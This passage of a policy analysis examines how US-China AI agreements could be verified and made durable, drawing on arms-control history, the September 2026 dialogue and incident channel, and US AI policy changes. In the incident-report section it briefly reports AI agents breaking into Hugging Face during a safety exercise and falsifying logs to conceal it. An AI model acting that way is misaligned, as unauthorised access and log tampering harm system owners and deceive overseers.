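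Each step in the loop is plausible, but Daley's evidence is a set of historical examples, not a case of the whole loop operating in AI. The loop can also run the other way, as it did when the joint measurements of 1988 reduced the doubt that had blocked the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. However, a monitor inside a data centre could reveal much more than a cable beside a nuclear bomb, which probably revealed little except the yield.

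### When another layer makes agreement harder

An extra layer of verification makes agreement easier if the monitoring state will ask for less access in return. In the 1963 example, better seismometers would have made agreement easier because they would have made three inspections almost as good as seven without revealing anything new about Soviet secrets.

A new kind of monitoring data makes agreement harder if the monitoring state adds it to all its old demands, or if it reveals more in combination with the old data. Suppose a host will accept ten units of exposure, and that chip counts, power readings and network records each expose three (all these figures are invented). If all three together also reveal the developer's training schedule, worth another four, the total is thirteen rather than nine. The host will refuse, though it would have accepted any two of the three.

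Disclosure risks can therefore be complements in the same way as a limit and its verification. The previous section's case for several layers considered only how much each adds to detection, but negotiators also have to consider how much each adds to exposure. If a new layer would raise the chance of detection from 79% to 82% but makes the host reject the whole package, the parties lose far more than the three percentage points they would have gained. Negotiators should probably ask which existing demand a new layer would replace. A layer that replaces nothing may still be worth having as a backup, which the parties could keep switched off until another layer fails.

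### Separating the answer from the secrets

Daley's main remedy is what he calls *filterability*. Verifiers should get the answer to the compliance question separately from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise that verifiers will ignore whatever else they see is not enough. Daley wants a technical body to state what each method can reveal beyond the answer, and to test how much leaks when verifiers repeat their questions or combine the results with other data.

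During START inspections, a simple shield hid the design of American warheads. It also hid any empty spaces on the missile, which inspectors would have needed to see to verify the Moscow Treaty's limit. The fingerprinting proposal for data centres would also restrict what verifiers see, since the host would keep its data and hand over only the samples they chose.

Researchers have shown little about whether filtering works for AI. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that filtering would work across a whole agreement, against a state trying to learn more. Filters also can't control what a rival's intelligence agencies infer from satellite images, hiring or scientific papers.

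Filtering can also conflict with early warning. In the weekly certificate example, the host could hide its schedule by giving one answer every three months. But 10,000 chips can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so the answer might arrive almost three months after the model was finished. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". As a compromise, the host could give routine answers infrequently, and the equipment could send an immediate alert only if it detected an undeclared run. The host would then reveal its schedule less often, though a false alarm would expose it to an unnecessary investigation.

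Daley's second remedy is to test the doubts before opponents can use them. Experts trusted by both sides would try to evade the system under conditions agreed in advance, and other teams would repeat the tests. They would publish the results with the margin of error but keep the methods secret. Governments could then write a standard into the agreement, such as an 80% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 14 days. A legislator could still demand 95%, but would have to explain why a standard both governments had accepted was no longer good enough. Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not break it.

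### Declaring training runs without capping them

The agreement Daley uses to work through these problems doesn't cap capability. Developers could train models as large as they liked, but the United States and China could carry out training runs above a certain size only if the runs were declared in advance and monitored. National laws would require developers, cloud companies and the owners of large clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare selected records with chip inventories and ask for access if something didn't match.

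This gives each side advance warning. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, which would take about 29 days. If the developer has to declare the run 30 days before it starts, the rival government has about two months to prepare for the new model. Without a declaration, the government might learn of the model only when it is released.

Daley thinks both governments could want this if they expect the competition to continue, if neither believes that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency effort to catch up would be worse for them than giving up secrecy. If a large lead could become decisive, the leader would lose by giving warning. President Trump seems to see American interests in roughly that way. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "When you're leading, you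 don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about sharing in general, not a proposal to declare training runs, but his reasoning would apply to such a proposal too.

A declaration agreement could come before a cap, because the cap could reuse much of what the agreement set up. The governments would already have an inventory, a secretariat, definitions of a chip and a training run, and some experience of challenging each other's figures. They would still have to agree on the cap, which may be the hardest part politically, but they would know whether they could check compliance with it.

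Exchanging information could also replace a limit. A government that mainly fears surprise might see no reason to accept a cap once it gets two months' warning of large runs. Declarations might also speed up the competition if one side's announcement of a very large run led the other to start its own. On balance, declared and monitored runs seem to be good preparation for a cap. Talks and incident reports are weaker preparation because they can go on for years without anyone counting chips.

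### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talks and incident reports. Their officials held a first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese account). According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) notes that the two governments then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks.

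The United States and China announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington that September. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange by November and have a bilateral communication channel for incidents (American fact sheet, quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The Chinese statement, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same three elements but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

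The published statements leave out most of the details the channel would need to work. Stan reports that the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what notifications each side would give the other. Neither statement mentions a deadline, a duty to reply or any way to check a report, and neither contains a limit on AI.

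Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But it is unclear whether the Dialogue held a session. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced one or said that the incident channel was open. The two countries' new Board of Trade, by contrast, held its first meeting by video on 13 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,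 tech disputes linger*).

Bessent also told CNBC that both presidents agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. By Bessent's account, then, the two countries agreed in November to a limit without verification. Nothing published connects it to their September information exchange, which included no limit.

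Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details and no date for negotiating them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### A first step or a place to stop

The case for the channel is that it gives officials a reason to settle practical questions while little is at stake. In July, before the talks resumed, the technology analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). A later cap would need the same definitions. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If the first few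 reports officials exchange prove accurate, they will also have some basis for judging a declaration about a training run.

The argument against the channel is that governments can point to it whenever someone asks for more. McGuire said the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). The gap after Geneva also shows how easily talks can stop when nothing depends on them.

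The channel can't have displaced a cap in September 2026, because neither government was publicly offering one, but it could displace one later. Trump's talk of guardrails suggests that the channel has not stopped discussion of limits, although nothing shows that it helped start it. A better test would be whether the two sides agree on a definition of an incident and use it. If they are still only exchanging views after a year or so, the channel is probably a substitute for something more demanding. Even then it would have some value, because a warning about a runaway AI agent is useful even if no limit follows.

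### What an incident report should contain

The two governments have not published a form for these reports, but experts interviewed by VOA described incidents that would likely trigger one. Triolo suggested an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected reports mainly about incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital's computers offline. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks and thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

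A minimum useful report would probably need to cover:

- when the incident began, when somebody discovered it, and whether it is still going on
- which networks or services in the other country it may affect
- whether the sender believes it was an accident, misuse by someone else or unknown, and how sure it is
- technical details that let the other side find and block the activity, such as the addresses the agent used
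- what the sender has done to stop it, and what it wants the other side to do or avoid doing
- a contact who can answer questions at any hour, and the time of the next update.

An incident report would not need to include the model's weights, its design, the amount of computation used to train it or the purpose of the project. The most useful technical details are those the receiver can check against its own records. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network from four addresses, the hospital's logs should already contain them, so Washington would reveal little by naming them. Beijing could then confirm part of the report without trusting Washington. It still couldn't be sure that the break-in was an accident, since a government could describe a deliberate attack as one.

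The sender should be allowed to answer "unknown". Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to falsify logs to hide it, according to reporting that VOA cites. A developer in that position may need days to find out what happened. A first report within a few hours and a fuller one within 48 hours would be more useful than a complete report a week later. The receiver should have to acknowledge the first report and answer questions, as members do under the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities.

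Governments also can't report incidents that their companies haven't told them about. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. American companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they will monitor models for unexpected access to other systems (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These steps should help the companies notice incidents, but the milestones the White House announced do not require them to report incidents to the government.

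## Keeping the agreements in force when governments change

The White House accord, the incident channel with China and any future training cap would all have to outlast the people who agreed to them. An American president serves for eight years at most, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took sixteen years to get from signature to entry into force. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the "type shift" problem. In standard models of how states make promises believable, each state has a fixed "type", such as how willing it is to exploit an advantage. But a state's type can change, because new people make the decisions or because the same people change their goals. Their paper is about how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but both kinds of change have also harmed past arms-control agreements.

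### Ten agreements and who ended them

| Agreement | Legal form | Notice to leave | Concluded by | Ended or renewed by | What ended first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's safeguards agreement (1974) | Binding agreement with the IAEA, required by the NPT | 3 months, by leaving the NPT | The Shah's government | Still in force, but Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 | Most inspections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Ratified treaty | 6 months | Nixon, Brezhnev | G. W. Bush left in 2002 | Everything together |
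| SALT II (1979) | Signed, never ratified | None needed | Carter, Brezhnev | Reagan dropped the limits in 1986 | The limits (it had no inspections) |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ratified treaty | 6 months | Reagan, Gorbachev | Trump left in 2019 | Inspections, in 2001, as planned |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | Ratified treaty | 150 days | G. H. W. Bush, Gorbachev and others | Putin suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 | For Russia, everything together |
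| START I (1991) | Ratified treaty | 6 months | G. H. W. Bush, Gorbachev | Expired in 2009 under Obama and Medvedev | Everything together |
| Open Skies (1992) | Ratified treaty | 6 months | G. H. W. Bush, Yeltsin and others | Trump left in 2020, Putin in 2021 | Flights over the United States, then over Russia |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Ratified treaty | 3 months | G. W. Bush, Putin | Obama and Medvedev replaced it in 2011 | The inspections it borrowed from START I |
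| New START (2010) | Ratified treaty | 3 months | Obama, Medvedev | Biden and Putin renewed it in 2021, Putin suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 | Inspections |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Political commitment | None | Obama, Rouhani and others | Trump left in 2018, and Iran stopped in steps from 2019 to 2021 | American sanctions relief, then Iran's limits |

Two of the ten agreements ended without any government breaking them off: START I expired, and New START replaced the Moscow Treaty. In each of the other eight, one government was the first to stop. Four of those eight ended after a change of government, meaning that the leader responsible was in the first term after taking over from someone who had kept the agreement. These were the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, Open Skies and the Iran deal, and the United States made the decision in all four cases.

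The other four do not qualify. Reagan was in his sixth year as president when he abandoned the SALT II limits. Putin had been president for seven years when he suspended the CFE Treaty, and he suspended New START two years after extending it himself. Iran's suspension of cooperation with the IAEA is a judgement call, because President Masoud Pezeshkian had been in office for less than a year. But the election is an unlikely cause, since he signed the law eight days after Israel and the United States stopped bombing Iran.

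Eight cases, split evenly, are too few to show with any precision how often changes of government cause these endings. If the eight were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 16% and 84%. But they are not a random sample, since the table was compiled to cover well-known agreements, and one president accounts for three of the four American exits. The causes are also mixed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Obama administration had accused Russia of violating both the INF Treaty and Open Skies before Trump took office.

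The American presidency has passed from one party to the other eight times since 1972, but only two of the new presidents, those who took office in 2001 and 2017, formally left at least one agreement in the table during the term that followed. Reagan campaigned against SALT II but observed its limits for five years. In 2021 a change of government kept an agreement in force, when Biden renewed New START two days before it was due to expire.

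The record shows that an agreement is not safe just because the same leader stays in power. It also gives other countries reason to expect that a new American president may leave a treaty the Senate approved. It isn't enough to estimate the probability of either event, and it shows almost nothing about what a new Russian leader would do, since Putin has dominated Russian policy since 2000.

As the last column shows, inspections ended before the limits did under the INF Treaty, the Moscow Treaty and New START. Under the Iran deal, the limits failed first, while inspectors were still in place to record it.

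### The Iran deal and the agreements beneath it

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme from the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA checked those limits, but its inspectors got their rights from several places:

- Iran's *safeguards agreement* of 1974, which the NPT requires, lets inspectors check the nuclear material and facilities that Iran declares.
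- The *Additional Protocol* gives them more information and lets them visit other sites. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force, and has twice applied it voluntarily and twice stopped.
- The *deal itself* added daily access to the enrichment plants, electronic seals, instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and tracking of uranium ore concentrate and centrifuge parts. (Centrifuges are the spinning machines that enrich uranium.)

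According to the IAEA, by early 2018 its inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran and had put about 2,000 seals on material and equipment there. About half of the surveillance images the agency collected worldwide came from Iran.

#### After the American exit in 2018

Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and brought back sanctions, but inspections continued as before. In August, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) reported that Iran had 139.4 kg of enriched uranium, below the deal's limit of 202.8 kg. Iran had enriched none of it above the agreed 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors. Inspectors could enter both enrichment plants daily and had visited every site they needed to.

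Funding also continued after one government left. The work cost €9.2 million a year, of which €5.1 million had to come from voluntary contributions in 2018. By late August the agency had €6.5 million in voluntary contributions available.

Iran kept to the limits for a year without American sanctions relief. Then, from May 2019, it dropped them one at a time, while the inspectors stayed and reported each step.

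#### After Iran cut access in 2021

According to the Arms Control Association, to push Washington into lifting sanctions faster, Iran's parliament passed a law in December 2020 that required the government to reduce inspectors' access. In a letter to the IAEA, printed in IAEA (2021), Iran listed eight "voluntary transparency measures" that it would stop on 23 February 2021, including the Additional Protocol and everything the deal had added.

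The safeguards agreement was not on the list. In a joint statement reproduced by Iran Watch, Iran and the agency agreed that Iran would go on applying it "fully and without limitation". They also reached a temporary understanding to preserve some monitoring. Equipment would keep recording for three months, and the data would be lost if the United States had not lifted its sanctions by then. They kept some version of this arrangement going until June 2022, when Iran removed all the equipment the agency had installed for the deal.

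A table in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists when inspectors last checked each of Iran's commitments. They checked the enrichment plants and the uranium stock in May and June 2025, but had not checked centrifuge manufacturing, ore concentrate or heavy water since February 2021. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, and a newly built centrifuge doesn't contain any. Inspectors could therefore still measure how much uranium Iran was enriching, but didn't know how many spare centrifuges it was building. The agency says it can never restore its knowledge of the centrifuges.

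The remaining inspections still provided detailed information about Iran's uranium. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, about 49 times the old ceiling. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that 440.9 kg.

#### Since the attacks of 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

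The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes the attempts to restore inspections. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the agency's Board adopted a resolution demanding detailed reports on Iran's uranium. Inspectors kept some access, and by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant (PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped the inspections again.

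When the Board met in November 2026, the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

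Elsewhere the agency relies mainly on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it saw vehicles moving regularly around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60%, but it could not tell what they were carrying. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran announced on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

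| Period | The deal's limits | Access under the deal and the Additional Protocol | Ordinary safeguards inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2016 – May 2018 | Kept | Yes | Yes |
| May 2018 – May 2019 | Kept by Iran after the United States left | Yes | Yes |
| May 2019 – Feb 2021 | Dropped in steps | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 2021 – June 2025 | Not kept | No, apart from some recording equipment until June 2022 | Yes |
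| Since June 2025 | Not kept | No | Interrupted twice, now only at Bushehr |

Inspections continued under Iran's older safeguards agreement for seven years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, and for four years after Iran ended the extra access the deal had given inspectors. The Shah's government had signed the older agreement, and it had already survived the 1979 revolution. If the inspectors' rights had come only from the deal, Iran could have ended all of them in February 2021 without breaking a binding obligation.

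Separation may also have made it easier for Iran to drop the voluntary measures. Its envoy said that cooperation would now be based "solely" on the safeguards agreement, and that Iran would resume the voluntary measures once the United States lifted its sanctions (International Crisis Group). Iran could stop the inspections it disliked, bargain over their return, and still claim to be meeting its legal duties.

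The safeguards agreement also depends on the NPT and lasts only as long as Iran remains a member. Members of Iran's parliament have registered bills to leave the treaty, and a senior member said on 23 November 2026 that parliament would act quickly if the state decided to withdraw (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Three months after giving notice, Iran would be free of both the ban on nuclear weapons and the inspections.

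### What helps an agreement last, and what it costs

Ratification makes a promise binding, and most treaties then require notice before a state can leave. Russia had six months to prepare for the American exit from the ABM Treaty, while Iran had no notice period before the United States left the unratified 2015 nuclear deal. However, ratification protects a treaty much less in the United States than one might expect. The Senate has to approve a treaty, but presidents have claimed the right to withdraw from one without its consent. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued President George W. Bush over his withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a judge dismissed the case. Congress later passed a law requiring 120 days' notice before an exit from the Open Skies Treaty, and the Trump administration disregarded it. Of the four American exits that followed a change of government, three were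 from ratified treaties.

Ratification takes time and may never happen. Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured the share of signatories that had not ratified each agreement in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. The share was 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty. For the Iran deal it was 100% by design, because the negotiators made it a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate. The share was not significantly related to a treaty's dispute procedures, or to whether it had two members or many.

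Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a long wait for ratification is dangerous because a new government may take office first. That is plausible, although their data don't test it directly. Events can also stall ratification while the government that signed the treaty is still in office. Carter signed SALT II in June 1979 and asked the Senate to stop considering it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

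*Domestic law* can keep an obligation in force when ministers lose interest, since repealing a statute takes another vote. It can also make a withdrawal harder to reverse. Iran's law of December 2020 bound a government that wanted to revive the nuclear deal, and its law of July 2025 lets inspectors return only after the Supreme National Security Council finds that certain conditions are met. Statutes are also slow to change. If better algorithms require an AI threshold to fall every year, a legislature that wrote the number into law would have to vote every year or let officials adjust it.

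*A standing agency with its own budget* can keep working while governments argue. The IAEA still had 122 inspectors designated for Iran in 2025, and it has kept reporting to its Board every quarter, even when it had little to report. Its members pay for this work whether or not it yields any access. But the agency is only partly independent. In 2025 the extra work in Iran cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary pledges that would run out in January 2026. The donor-funded share had fallen from 55% in 2018 to 44%, but a few donors could still have ended much of the work by not renewing their pledges.

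Staggering the agreements' expiry dates prevents one bad year from ending them all. But it can also leave a capability limit in force after the agreement used to verify it has expired, which is how the Moscow Treaty was left without inspections. Staggered dates also mean more negotiations, and each renewal gives a government an opportunity to ask for something in return.

*Support from leaders with a hawkish reputation* makes approval easier. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that hawkish American presidents have an advantage in getting arms control ratified, while dovish ones have to make concessions to win support. The votes fit this fairly well. The Senate approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 to 5. It approved Obama's New START by 71 to 26, after he had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

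It is less clear whether hawks' treaties also last longer. Nixon's ABM Treaty and Reagan's INF Treaty each lasted about thirty years, while Carter's SALT II never entered into force and the United States left Obama's Iran deal after less than three years. But Republican presidents ended all four, including the two that Republicans had signed. Waiting for a hawk also delays an agreement, and a hawk who distrusts inspections may produce one as minimal as the Moscow Treaty.

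Support from hawks might matter because voters rarely punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would do so over AI, particularly if breaking the promise seemed to benefit the United States. If an agreement has supporters in both parties, at least someone at home has a reason to object when a president breaks it.

### American AI arrangements since January 2025

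The United States has already changed governments once since it began to regulate advanced AI. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, describes the main policy reversals. Steven Koonin, a physicist who served in the Obama administration, is sceptical of attempts to restrain AI development.

The US reporting rule for large training runs did not survive the change of president. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers report runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. It also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but hadn't finished it when Trump took office. He revoked the order on his first day, which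 required no vote in Congress, and the duty to report appears to have ended with it.

The same threshold lives on in California's SB 53. That law rests on a vote of the state legislature, so an executive order can't simply cancel it. Trump issued an order in December 2025 that sought to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a single national standard. If Congress agrees, the state law could go too. (Koonin writes that New York's RAISE Act has also taken effect, but its duties start in January 2027.)

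The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside its standards agency, to test advanced models and write guidance. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its job now includes assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the department considers burdensome to American companies. A cabinet secretary could change the institute's purpose by announcement because the department had created it under its general powers, without a statute of its own.

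It probably lasted because the new administration had a use for people who could test models. Koonin reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share their models with federal evaluators. Nothing in the order may be read as authorising licences or approval before release, and Trump had already withdrawn a more ambitious draft. An international inspectorate might find experienced staff in such a body, but the body would have no power to compel companies.

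The *2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons*, which Biden and Xi issued about two months before Biden left office, is harder to classify. Neither government appears to have disowned it, but it has no legal force, and Trump's officials have since described a different, unwritten understanding about major military operations. The principle has better support in US law. The annual defence law that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and repealing that provision would take another act of Congress. China has made no comparable provision public, and it has not had a change of leader that would test the statement. The US–China dialogue of September 2026 has no firmer basis than the statement.

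The *White House accord of September 2026* has not faced a change of government, and won't until January 2029 if Trump serves out his term. Because it is voluntary, it has almost no legal basis. A future president could ignore it without having to revoke anything, and so could the companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment which found that AI companies met, on average, 53% of their earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. The auditors that companies have promised to hire by the end of 2026 may be the most durable part of the accord, because their contracts can continue after a change of government.

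The order with the strictest duty disappeared, the institution survived with a different purpose, and the least demanding statement remains in place. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but an arrangement's legal form and its usefulness to the next government both seem to have mattered.

Koonin argues more broadly that no administration could sustain limits on AI development for long, because the people who would lose from them include doctors, farmers and eventually most patients. He has a point about a training cap, which could deprive voters of benefits such as a better cancer test, as giving up nuclear weapons never did. The argument is much weaker against a chip registry, which would not stop anyone from developing a medical model and could help governments act against smugglers. A registry might therefore survive an election that a cap would not.

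### One treaty or several

Trump's first term is the strongest evidence that separate agreements don't protect one another from a government that opposes them. He withdrew from the Iran deal in May 2018, the INF Treaty in August 2019 and Open Skies in November 2020. In *U.S. Withdrawal From Open Skies Bolsters Case for New Strategic Regime* (May 2020), Trenin saw a consistent policy in these decisions and expected New START to be next.

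But New START survived because Trump ran out of time. In late 2020 his officials offered to extend it for one year in exchange for a one-year freeze on all warheads. Russia accepted the freeze in principle but refused the inspections that would have verified it. Trump's term ended sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire. If a single treaty had contained the limits on long-range missiles, the INF ban and the overflights, he might have left all of it in 2019. Trenin had also predicted that New START would be the last treaty of its kind even if "a miracle" extended it, and so far no similar treaty has followed.

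A small calculation shows when separation is worth it. Suppose a training cap and a chip registry are worth 10 together, the registry is worth 4 alone and the cap 2 alone (all these figures are invented). In a single treaty, suppose that both have an 80% chance of surviving a change of government, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If they are in separate agreements and each has an independent 80% chance, then both survive 64% of the time, and each survives alone 16% of the time:

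0.64 × 10 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.16 × 2 = 7.36

Separating the two instruments reduces the risk of losing everything from 20% to 4%, but it also lowers the expected value, because they are worth less apart than together. This holds for any survival rate between 0 and 100%. If separation does not change the survival rates, it raises the expected value only when the instruments are substitutes, meaning that their individual values add up to more than their value together. A limit and its verification are usually complements, so by this reasoning they belong in one treaty.

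Separating the agreements can still be the better choice if it makes each one more likely to survive. In the example, each agreement would need a survival rate of about 85% for the separate versions to match the single treaty. A registry with its own agency, its own budget and a second use that a future government would want to keep seems able to reach that rate. It is less clear that the cap would, because a government that could leave it and still receive data on its rival's chips would lose less by leaving. The drafters could reduce that temptation by giving full registry data only to states that accept the cap, but this would make the registry less useful to everyone else.

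If a government's exit from each agreement depends on the same hostility to all AI agreements, treating the 80% chances as independent is too optimistic, and the separate agreements behave more like one treaty. Different expiry dates help somewhat, because the hostile government may leave office before the last agreement expires.

Governments can also undo the separation by linking agreements politically. Russia's parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut long-range warheads further, on conditions that tied it to the ABM Treaty. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II. A legislature voting on an AI registry could likewise make its approval conditional on the cap or on chip exports. Negotiators who want the registry to continue if the cap ends would have to watch for such conditions in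 every parliament that ratifies it.
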